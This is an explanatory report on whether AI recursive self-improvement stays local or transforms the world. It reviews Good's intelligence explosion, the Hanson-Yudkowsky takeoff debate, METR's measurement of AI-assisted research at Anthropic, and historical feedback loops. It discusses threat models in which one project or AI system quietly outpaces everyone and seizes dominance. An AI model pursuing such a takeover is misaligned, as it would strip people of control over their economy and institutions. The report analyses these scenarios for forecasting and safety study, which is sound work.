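# Local self-improvement in AI and its global effects

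## What local self-improvement and global effects mean

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system's gains in ability help produce its next gains. The system may edit its own code or help build its successor. Either way, the process starts locally, within the single activity of AI research and usually within one company. Mathematicians, economists and AI researchers have argued for some sixty years about whether such a local process could have a transformative effect, meaning a change in the world economy or the balance of power comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The question has become practical now that AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones.

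### Good's argument and the dispute of 2008

The classic statement of the idea is the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 paper by Good, and also lists Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would at some stage take control.

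Good expected the effect to be enormous. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world and suggested a million times as much for an ultraintelligent machine (a "megakeynes"), though he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. He also thought that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human intellect could probably get an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He wrongly predicted that the ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

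Much of the argument's force comes from Good's definition of the machine as better than people at everything. This lets him avoid the question of whether a machine that is good at designing machines is also good at running a company or planning a war. The argument also doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". A better designer faces a harder design problem, because its predecessors have already found the easier improvements. If the difficulty rises faster than the ability, progress slows down even though each machine is better than the last.

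The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extended Good's argument and popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". In late 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in a long series of blog posts, later published as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools can each help improve the others. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself and repeats the cycle until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance, and why anyone who doubts UberTool should believe the same story about a small team of AI minds. Yudkowsky thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over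 the world and earlier tool-building teams had not.

He also suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff" as a better title for one of Hanson's posts, and it is a fair name for the whole dispute. Hanson doubted that one small project's system would quickly become more powerful than the rest of the world. He called that outcome a local explosion, and Yudkowsky's "foom" means nearly the same thing. An introduction to Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a sceptical essay, describes belief in a fast takeoff as widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs.

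### Loops, elasticities and diminishing returns

A feedback loop is a process whose output later becomes an input to the same process, as when a gardener saves part of each harvest for seed. In AI, a better model helps engineers write better training code, which helps to produce a better model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that most technologies arguably have such feedback effects, and that AI has had them for a long time. We therefore learn very little from finding a loop unless we also know how strong it is.

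Economists measure strength with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If a bakery hires one percent more bakers, keeps the same ovens, and gets 0.4 percent more bread, the elasticity of bread to bakers is 0.4. A loop usually has several steps like this, and its strength is the product of their elasticities. Suppose that making algorithms one percent more efficient makes a model 0.5 percent more capable, and that making the model one percent more capable speeds up the search for better algorithms by 0.4 percent. The strength of that loop is 0.5 times 0.4, or 0.2. Because the elasticities multiply, a single step with an elasticity near zero is enough to make the whole loop weak.

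Diminishing returns means that further improvements tend to take more effort than earlier ones. Someone who takes up running may cut several minutes from their ten-kilometre time in the first few months, then train for a year to lose another thirty seconds. In research, ideas similarly become harder to find. An AI system that improves AI becomes more capable with each round, but it also faces a harder problem. The argument about runaway progress is largely about whether the system's ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving it further.

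### Four terms that people run together

Cunningham and colleagues reasonably object that writers use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently and treat it as interchangeable with several stronger ideas. They leave the term out of their table of definitions. The table below includes it, defined broadly, and uses their definitions for the other three terms.

| Term | Meaning | What may still be missing |
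|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | An AI system's gains in ability help produce its next gains | People may do most of the work, and the gains may be small |
| Automated AI research | AI makes technological improvements on its own, at least equal to those of human researchers and at the same cost | Progress may still slow down |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power | The speed-up may be temporary, or may touch only some abilities |
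| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time | Physical limits would stop any real system first |

Usage varies most for the term in the first row, recursive self-improvement. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it both to systems that edit themselves and to systems that build a successor, even when humans still do almost all the work, and whether the gains explode, only multiply the speed of progress, or fizzle out. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), likewise applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement is already happening under the broad definition but is still a forecast under the narrow one. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios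 in May 2026 that he saw a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

Salvaggio (2026) asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what the "self" is. At present, what improves looks more like a whole laboratory, with its engineers, chips and models, than a single program rewriting itself. The broad definition still covers this case, but a shortage of any of those ingredients can then slow the loop.

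Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between "automatability", meaning what research AI could do, and automation, meaning what research companies actually hand over to it. Slow adoption or regulation could keep people in research jobs long after AI could replace them.

Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from automated design. The economists reply that the explosion may not follow, because of diminishing returns or because the loop runs short of something it needs, such as computing power for experiments. The last two rows are also distinct, because Ord shows that progress can outrun every exponential curve without reaching infinity at a fixed date. He is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real system would reach infinity. Good and most later writers use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a very fast and very large rise in ability.

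### Three ways a loop can stay contained

Most feedback loops do not change the world because something limits their gains. In this report, a loop is "contained" if its gains fade, stay within one range of abilities, or stay within one project. This differs from the usual meaning in security engineering, where containment is locking an AI system inside a closed test environment.

Gains fade when a process runs into diminishing returns or a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50 percent efficiency, rewriting it can at most double that. An AI system that is very good at rewriting kernels would progress quickly at first and then run out of things to improve.

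Gains can also continue but stay narrow. Narrow capabilities help to improve AI algorithms, while broad capabilities raise output in the wider economy. For example, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. On its own, this improvement is little evidence of whether the model could run a clinical trial. Models also improved at many other things over the same period, so the example doesn't show that AI's gains are narrow overall.

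The remaining possibility is that a project keeps its gains to itself. For example, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

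Fading gains and narrow gains both make a transformative effect less likely. Gains that one project keeps secret are less likely to benefit everyone, but they may be *more* likely to change the balance of power. UberTool plans to change it this way, by sharing nothing and coming out only when nobody can compete. "Local" can therefore describe either an outcome in which little happens outside the laboratory or the first stage of a local explosion.

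### The argument in five steps

The case that an AI loop could transform the world, even though most loops stay contained, can be set out like this:

1. AI can improve AI.
2. The resulting loop is strong enough to matter.
3. The gains reach abilities other than AI research.
4. Those abilities change the world economy or the balance of power.
5. The record of loops that stayed contained does not rule this out.

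Good got the first and third steps from his definition. For the AI systems that exist, someone has to establish each of them separately.

The first step is the least controversial. Ord lists cases going back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, as Anthropic acknowledges, but the direction is hard to dispute. The second step is much less settled. Using a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

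The third step fails if the gains are narrow. The fourth could fail even if they are broad, because output may depend on weak links, which are tasks that an abundance of other things cannot replace. Anthropic concedes this, saying that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. The steps also interact, since a company that earns more from its models can buy more chips, which strengthens the loop in step 2.

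Unlike the earlier steps, step 5 answers an objection, so it only needs to show that history leaves the possibility open. It doesn't settle how much doubt the historical record should cast on steps 2 to 4, the question Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about most.

Step 2 uses the phrase "strong enough to matter" instead of "self-sustaining" because a loop can have large effects even if it fades. Suppose one improvement makes possible a second that is half as large, which makes possible a third that is half as large as the second, and so on. The improvements add up to twice the first one. If each is nine tenths as large as the one before, they add up to ten times the first.

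METR's findings at Anthropic suggest a real boost but show no evidence of runaway self-improvement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with AI assistance tentatively accounting for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the low end would mean almost no acceleration. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Salvaggio is even warier, noting the redactions and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

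But if the doubling is right and only the leader doubles its pace, a rival that stays six months behind has to make up what used to be a year's progress, rather than six months' worth. Ord gives this as one reason why recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, and the arithmetic holds even without an intelligence explosion.

Global effects may not require the self-improvement loop to continue. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if model capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level, because most of the economy had not yet absorbed them. Anthropic sells these models and so has an interest in saying this, but it can point to Project Glasswing, where Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Conversely, in Cunningham and colleagues' economic model, algorithms can improve at an ever-increasing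 rate without economic output accelerating, because the abilities that drive the loop are not the ones the economy needs.

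## Feedback loops that stayed contained, and two that did not

Hanson began his UberTool story with ordinary tools and didn't bring in AI until his third post, so that readers could judge the plan of a self-improving project before they knew what he would compare it with. Much of his later argument with Yudkowsky was about real cases of self-improvement. Most of these feedback loops faded or stayed narrow, but Yudkowsky's counterexamples, the first replicating molecules and the human brain, reshaped the planet.

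### Tools that improve tools

In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. A lathe cuts the parts for a milling machine, and the milling machine helps make a more accurate lathe. When such a cycle is short and its links are strong, the whole set of tools may improve quickly in what Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. He thinks these storms usually end soon. By his count, only three in human history (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) caused a large, lasting increase in the world economy's growth rate.

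UberTool bets that it can deliberately start a runaway feedback loop by spending millions on a promising set of tools. No single step in the plan is strange, but the company expects to make a strangely large amount of progress internally while the rest of the world carries on as before.

Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need an innovation clearly larger than farming, on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains. He also said he would distrust an UberTool that talked to investors about discounted cash flows, since its founders wouldn't be acting as if they believed their own plan. Hanson then gave the example of a real person who had come close to trying such a plan.

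### Engelbart's laboratory

Douglas Engelbart was an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who wanted to use computers to make people better at solving hard problems. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), written for the US Air Force, he treated a trained person and their equipment, language and working methods as one system. He proposed to pursue the quickest gains first, then use the added effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He would start with computer programmers, partly because it is easy to check whether a program works. He expected any one improvement to trigger a chain of others, and saw no reason why the total gain should not match the progress in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

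This is nearly UberTool's plan, but without the secrecy or the aim of domination. Engelbart called the method bootstrapping. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) says he equipped his own staff first, so that they could build more sophisticated tools sooner. They wrote, edited, scheduled and ran programs on a system called NLS, which they also used to develop NLS itself. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, began paying for the work in 1963. On 9 December 1968 Engelbart showed the results to a conference in San Francisco, using a mouse to edit text on a screen while colleagues in Menlo Park worked on the same document by video link. People later called it "the mother of all demos". Hanson asked what odds a sensible observer at the time would have given this team of taking over the world.

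Engelbart's team did not take over anything. Hanson's summary, that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed, simplifies the history. Several of the engineers who had built NLS left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new research centre, PARC. Engelbart had volunteered to run the information centre of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, hoping that researchers at other sites would take up NLS. Most of them wanted a library, and simpler programs met their need for email. In 1972 one of his own staff reported that people at a network meeting thought the laboratory "somewhat of a joke". That year Engelbart made everyone attend weekly discussion groups on how they worked together, which brought out more conflict than they settled. ARPA stopped its funding in 1974, according to Bardini and Friedewald, and the institute sold the system to a computer services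 company, Tymshare, in 1977.

Hanson argues that a few key insights are not enough to make a tool effective. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He doubts it would have helped much if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see modern software demonstrated. Engelbart's later view fits this rather well. A year after the sale, he wrote in *Toward Integrated, Evolutionary Office Automation Systems* (1978) that his research could not have gone further without a community of real-world users, and that most of the hard problems left were human and organisational. The laboratory had about 50 people at its peak, according to the Computer History Museum. The wider community Hanson describes did eventually develop these ideas, but at Xerox, Apple, Microsoft and elsewhere.

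Yudkowsky gave a different explanation in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He argued that most of the work of thinking happens in brain processes that people cannot observe in themselves, and that better tools do not change those processes. He wrote that the situation would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. If the inventor of a word processor expects it to make writers 20% more productive, but fighting the typewriter was only a tenth as much of their work as the inventor believed, the real gain is 2%, because writers still have to come up with the sentences. The gain shrinks again if the team depends on outsiders. A laboratory that produces 1% of the technical progress it uses, and gets 50% better at producing it, speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent.

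Engelbart had considered this question and reached the opposite conclusion. He wrote in his 1962 report that a person's effectiveness has "little likelihood of being intelligence limited", so better methods and equipment could raise it considerably. Yudkowsky thinks this was Engelbart's mistake, though he admits to inferring a lot from a single paper.

Hanson had already objected to a shorter version of this argument, which Yudkowsky posted a day earlier. He asked whether Yudkowsky believed that modern office workers were only about 10% more productive than those of 1950, even at building better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as "recursive", when many earlier innovations had widened the range of things people could improve. Yudkowsky answered that the part of a gain that goes back into making the next gain is what matters, not general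 productivity. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that most of what the laboratory needed came from outside its loop, though Hanson points to a large community and Yudkowsky to brains that the tools couldn't alter. In terms of elasticities, better tools did little to speed up the making of further ones. On Yudkowsky's view, a machine that could do the engineers' thinking would bring the missing work inside the loop, but on Hanson's, the loop would still lack whatever the community learns from using the tools in thousands of different places.

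The history somewhat favours Hanson, since so much of the trouble was with users, but it is a poor test of either theory. Staff departures and a lost sponsor can end a strong feedback loop as easily as a weak one, and nobody seems to have measured whether Engelbart's team got faster at improving NLS as NLS got better. More usefully, the team worked with its own tools for about a decade, with steady funding and talented people, and never visibly pulled ahead of everyone else.

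### One pass of improvement and a loop

An optimising compiler is a simple example of a contained feedback loop. It translates the code that programmers write into instructions a machine can run, and makes the resulting program faster. Since the compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own code to produce a faster compiler. But the new compiler still applies the same set of improvements, so compiling the code a second time produces the same compiler again.

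Yudkowsky noticed that a compiler could be an exception if it searches for improvements until it runs out of time. A compiler that is 20% faster can search 20% further, and so may find a little more. If gains scale in proportion, which he calls unrealistic, the second pass brings the total speedup to 24% and the third to 24.8%, approaching a limit of 25%. Each gain is a fifth the size of the one before. The loop is real but weak, since all the later passes together add only a quarter of what the first pass gained.

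He made the same distinction with money. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. Their income rises to $100,500 and stays there. Someone else holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests four fifths of the interest, so their holdings compound at 4% a year. Both earn money from their money, but only the second has a lasting loop. One way to tell them apart is to imagine each receiving an extra $10,000. The first person spends it and earns no more the next year, while the second invests part of it and earns more from then on.

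The same test works for technology. Engineers have long used computers to design computer chips, which people often cite as proof that progress in chips already feeds on itself. Yudkowsky asked how fast Intel's engineers in 2008 would progress using computers from 1998, or sealed machines from 2018. Computing power was then doubling roughly every eighteen months. He guessed that the next doubling would take nineteen months with the old machines and seventeen with the new ones, though he said he was an outsider and invited anyone at Intel to correct him. If his guesses are about right, the loop exists but is weak, because computing speed was not what held the engineers back.

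Yudkowsky contrasted this with engineers who are software running on the chips they design. They would think twice as fast after each doubling, so if one doubling took eighteen months, the next would take nine. Chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. He did not offer this as a forecast, and Hanson complained that it left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models. It does show that the effect of an improved product depends heavily on where in the process it is used. Faster engineers would relieve most of the constraints on the process, not just the small one that a faster desktop computer relieves.

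AlphaChip is a recent case that falls between these. It is a Google AI system that decides where to place the large blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google has used it in designing several generations of the chips on which it trains its AI models, which makes the loop tighter than Intel's. Other chip designers have disputed how much it improves on existing layout software. Even if Google is right, layout is only one stage in making a chip. With a much better AlphaChip, the rest of the design, the testing and the construction of factories would still take about as long as before, so the gains probably stay narrow.

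### EURISKO

Unlike the previous examples, EURISKO was a program that could change its own reasoning rules, at least in a limited way. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, built it around heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding good designs. It also had heuristics for proposing new heuristics, and it could apply those to themselves. For instance, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. According to Yudkowsky, most of the intellectual effort went into finding a form for the heuristics that the program could modify without usually breaking them.

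EURISKO worked for a while. It designed fleets for Traveller, a space war game, and became champion without having played a human before. It also had some use in designing circuits. But its changes to itself led to too few further changes, even though Lenat pruned the heuristics by hand, and eventually he couldn't improve it any further.

Yudkowsky called EURISKO more recursive, in one important sense, than either human beings or natural selection, so a lack of recursion cannot be why it failed. He thought it failed because it was too weak. It made its changes blindly or by simple rules, and it lacked the general understanding that lets a person skip most of the bad options. Hanson objected that Lenat had his own theory of why EURISKO stalled, and that this theory led to his next project, Cyc. Yudkowsky thought Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge in a form computers could use,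 was a waste of Lenat's life.

Closing the loop isn't enough. EURISKO adds to the Engelbart case by showing that whatever is inside the loop must also be good enough at finding the next improvement. This is part of Yudkowsky's theory too. He expects most self-modifying programs to stall almost at once and a sufficiently capable one to take off, with little in between. His position is coherent, but it makes failures hard to learn from. When a loop fades, anyone who holds this position can say the system was still below the threshold, and a long run of such failures would look much the same whether the threshold was just ahead or didn't exist.

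### Replicators and human brains

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a loop can spread beyond where it started is the origin of life. For billions of years after the Big Bang, he wrote, nothing in the universe built on its own successes. A star that burned unusually long did not make later stars burn longer. Then a molecule, or perhaps a ring of chemicals that helped to produce one another, began to copy itself.

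The errors in the copies mattered more than the number of copies. Some faulty copies were better at copying, so they became more common, and copying them introduced new errors. This repeatedly produced new designs close to ones that already worked. An observer who had seen only stars and rocks would have had no precedent for what followed, and might well have expected the new molecule to fill its tidal pool and spread no further. Hanson accepted this history, except that he thought it more likely than not that life began before the Earth did.

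The first replicator started a feedback loop, since copies make more copies, and the effect was transformative. But this is not obviously the same kind of loop as an AI that improves its own design. The replicators changed enormously, while the process that improved them, random error followed by selection, stayed much the same. Yudkowsky himself wrote that natural selection "is not recursive". Sex, DNA and the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, are partial exceptions, because each made later innovations easier to reach. They may be the nearest thing in nature to a search that improves its own method, but they took an extremely long time to evolve. The first replicator also had no other search process to compete with, whereas an AI project starts out in a world full of capable people and companies.

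The human brain is a more complicated case because it combines two processes. In the first, evolution improved the brain. Yudkowsky guesses that modelling other minds helped with language, that language made politics possible, and that politics favoured those who could outwit their rivals. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, a modest change given its effects. Yudkowsky illustrates how surprising this was with an imaginary argument between two observers of early humans. The sceptic insists that chimpanzees, which share 95% of their genes with humans, should be able to do anything humans can about 95% as well.

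In the second process, brains stayed roughly constant while people built on earlier knowledge. Farming fed more people and tied them to one place. Settled life led to regular trade, which led to records of debt and then to writing. Food surpluses and cities let some people spend their whole lives on one subject. Each of these developments made the next discoveries easier, and historical change sped up.

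Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that people got from stone tools to computers by accumulating knowledge, without being able to use it to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. He takes this as a reason to expect faster progress from AI, which could improve itself in all three ways.

That may be right, but the same observation undercuts his account of Engelbart. By the standard he applied to the laboratory, civilisation was not recursive enough either, because better tools never made better brains. Yet its effects were transformative. Civilisation had far more people and far more time than Engelbart did, which is close to Hanson's explanation. This history also bears on whether a loop's effects have to begin with one small group. The brain gave a single species an advantage that others could not copy, because useful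 genes rarely cross between species. The knowledge that came afterwards, however, spread widely among people, by imitation as well as by conquest.

So neither counter-case contains the step that Yudkowsky's forecast relies on, in which an intelligent system redesigns its own intelligence and uses the result to do so again. EURISKO was an attempt at something like that step, and it stalled. The replicators and the brain show that a process can go vastly further than its early results suggest. The brain also shows that a fairly small change in a mind's design can have enormous consequences, which would matter for AI even if human engineers made every change and no feedback loop ever formed.

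### The cases compared

| Case | What fed back into what | What limited it | How far the effects reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engelbart's laboratory | Better software helped its makers to write better software | Unchanged brains, few outside users, departing staff and lost funding | The team's lead faded; its ideas spread worldwide through others |
| Compiler run on itself | A faster compiler had more time to search for speed-ups | A fixed set of possible improvements | One program, about 25% faster in Yudkowsky's example |
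| EURISKO | Heuristics helped to find better heuristics | Too little ability to find the next useful change | A war game and some circuit design, after which progress stalled |
| Chips used to design chips, including AlphaChip | Better chips ran better design software | Other stages of design and manufacture | Chips changed the world economy, but this loop probably added little to their progress |
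| First replicators | Copies made further copies, some of them better at copying | A slow, blind method of search that itself changed little | All life on Earth |
| Human brains and culture | Knowledge helped people to gain more knowledge and support more people | Brains that people could not redesign | The whole planet, over many thousands of years |

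## What past cases can and cannot show

Engelbart's laboratory and EURISKO stalled, while the first replicators and the human brain transformed the planet. A forecaster can turn a record like this into an estimate by choosing a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one, and using the frequency of the outcome in that set. Psychologists call this the outside view. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the causes at work in the particular case.

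The outside view became well regarded for its accuracy on everyday plans. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which people predicted when they would finish their Christmas shopping. Their predictions were far too optimistic, and became more so when they pictured where and how they would shop. They would have predicted more accurately by recalling when they finished the year before. People running a project often predict its course less accurately than outsiders who know only how similar projects went.

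Examples like these have plenty of past cases, and this year's shopping resembles last year's about as closely as earlier years resemble each other. It is much less clear whether an AI system that improves AI has a reference class this good.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson made the best-known attempt to find one. In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides history into eras of steady growth, separated by rare and sudden jumps to a faster rate. In roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million, doubling about every quarter of a million years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as the farming population did. Hanson tentatively adds an earlier era, in which animal brains grew.

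Each jump in the growth rate took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Most famous innovations, including fire, writing and computers, came within an era and did not change its basic growth rate.

If the next jump resembles the last two, Hanson wrote, the world economy will soon double every week to month. His own figures imply slower growth, with a doubling time between about three weeks (fifteen years divided by 250) and three months (fifteen years divided by 60). The hunting era lasted nine doublings and the farming era seven, while industry has already had ten, so another jump looks overdue. Comparing industry with the brain era, which lasted sixteen doublings, puts the jump at around 2075 instead.

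Hanson expected the jump to come from machines that could do most human mental work, probably software copies of scanned human brains. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for workers would affect almost everything. The machines would not have to redesign themselves, so Hanson was forecasting a transformative effect without a local explosion.

An obvious objection is that there are very few cases. Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum posts, doubts that two transitions can establish a series, let alone one that follows a simple formula. Ege Erdil, a researcher who had built a model of such transitions, replied that nobody can assume today's growth rate will last forever either, so any long-range forecast needs some model. Both are right. Although Hanson gave precise numbers, he was cautious, writing that it would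 be foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the patterns.

When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series broke, Hanson put the probability of a break between a quarter and a half, which is "one or two bits of surprise".

Later the same day, Hanson put the chance of a local explosion below 1%. He meant a single hand-coded AI going suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. By "hand-coded" he meant a program that people write, as opposed to a copied brain. Today's language models learn from data, so they don't fit either description very well.

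The growth modes cannot account for much of Hanson's confidence. If the series has a one in four chance of breaking, his total stays below 1% only if the chance of a takeover given a break is under 4%. If the chance of a break is one in two, the limit is 2%. Hanson's grounds for such low figures were mainly economists' research on innovation, together with his view that useful tools need thousands of small insights from many people.

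### When the causes change

Yudkowsky had a more basic objection, which was that counting works only for some kinds of problem. In the 2008 debate he matched three kinds of problem to three ways of forecasting:

- The strong inside view suits problems whose parts all behave predictably. Engineers could plot the path of the first moon rocket before anyone had launched one.
- The outside view suits problems that resemble many earlier ones in their causes, especially where people tend to be optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common.
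- The weak inside view is for new things with different causes underneath. The forecaster pictures how the process would work and draws only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments lean heavily one way. "Things should speed up here" is acceptable, but "the doubling time will halve" is not.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every eighteen months to two years. A graph by the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended this trend well past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked him whether it made sense to continue the curve that far. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep Moore's law going.

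Yudkowsky thought this was backwards. Chips improve because engineers work out how to improve them, so the pace must depend partly on how quickly the engineers think. Minds running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be very odd if they still took eighteen months to design the next generation of chips.

Kurzweil also suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. Chips may well get harder to improve at some point, but it would be a strange coincidence if that happened just as AI took over the research.

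The argument is a good objection to Kurzweil's graph, but we can't use it to estimate how large the speed-up would be, because designers also have to wait for experiments and factories. It is most convincing if the engineers change enormously. If AI makes human engineers only somewhat faster, the old trend is still a decent guide. Yudkowsky himself was content in 2008 for people to extend Moore's law to 2015.

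Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. American data had shown that lower unemployment went with higher inflation, a trade-off called the Phillips curve. This suggested that the government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the data came from a time when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the bank stopped doing this to push unemployment lower, employers and workers began to expect inflation and plan for it, and the curve shifted. The country ended up with both high inflation and high unemployment.

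Lucas concluded that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists should model what the policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the technology available to them. Replacing human researchers with AI is the equivalent of a new policy. A growth rate measured while humans did all the research may not hold after that change, even if it had been steady.

The Lucas critique is a reason to distrust an old curve, but it can't be used to derive a new one. It also applies to some of Yudkowsky's own evidence. He argues that better-designed minds are worth far more than extra minds, partly because no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual output. That relationship comes from evolved brains and might not hold for software.

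The weak inside view doesn't have much of a track record either. Yudkowsky found it hard to think of a historical case in which it had beaten simple extrapolation when the two disagreed. Psychologists have tested the outside view in experiments, but the weak inside view has no comparable support.

### Should new ideas prove themselves on familiar cases first?

Hanson objected to reasoning about causes with untested concepts, not to causal reasoning itself. He preferred to talk about abstractions, meaning descriptions that keep some features of a thing and ignore the rest. A hammer's weight and volume matter if you want to carry it in a toolkit, while its colour and texture matter if you want to hang it on a wall as decoration. Hanson concluded that whether a feature is "deep" or "surface" depends on what you want to know.

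For AI, Hanson trusted the abstractions economists use to study growth, because thousands of researchers had tried them on many different systems over decades. Yudkowsky relied on concepts such as optimisation, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Hanson thought Yudkowsky had largely worked these out himself, and that few other analysts had adopted them or tried them on varied cases.

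Hanson argued that because theories are easy to invent, people should test new ones "near", where they know a lot, before relying on them "far", where they know little. Yudkowsky quotes him as writing that "far is just the wrong place to try new things." He returned to the point in *Vet Abstractions*, calling it his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggested finding examples and checking which of the abstract claims hold for them.

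Yudkowsky guessed that Intel's engineers would be only slightly slower with ten-year-old computers. Checking this guess could, in principle, have come close to a test of his ideas about recursion in AI. If someone had checked it and a few dozen similar guesses, there would be much more reason to trust those ideas or to drop them.

One of Yudkowsky's replies was that old abstractions need a defence too, because deciding which cases belong together already involves a theory about causes. To use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, he wrote in the debate, "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there." He made the same point about the toolkit with the example of a thin pin ten feet long, which has little weight or volume but would be very annoying to pack. You notice this by imagining packing it, and then you add shape to your list of relevant features.

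Past data also fit many abstractions, and these lead to different forecasts. Yudkowsky lists processes that turned effort into results in very different ways:

- Each doubling of a chess program's computing power adds about the same number of points to its rating, so steady progress needs exponentially more computing.
- The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but it is doubtful that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.
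- Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*.

People can cite chess or science to argue that AI's gains will fade, or our ancestors to argue for an explosion. Yudkowsky wanted a single causal model that fitted all of these cases. He admitted that his own model gave only vague predictions, and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

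Hanson's rule protects well against theories flexible enough to explain anything, which is a real danger here, but it cannot settle this case in favour of growth economics. Economists have tested their ideas thoroughly on economies in which people do the research. Applying those ideas to an economy in which machines do the research also extends them from near cases to far ones.

### How the choice of class changes the answer

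The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, shows how much a forecast depends on what the forecaster counts. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule estimates the chance that it will happen on the next trial as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). This in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that a short run of failures doesn't give an estimate of zero. The rule assumes that before the first trial, every underlying frequency was equally likely.

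The first two counts in this table are invented for illustration.

| Reference class | Result so far | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Ten self-improving projects | No takeovers | 1/12, or about 8% |
| A thousand self-improving projects | No takeovers | 1/1,002, or about 0.1% |
| New kinds of search process: natural selection and human thought | Two out of two transformed the planet | 3/4, or 75% |
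| The same, plus animal learning and EURISKO | Two out of four | 3/6, or 50% |

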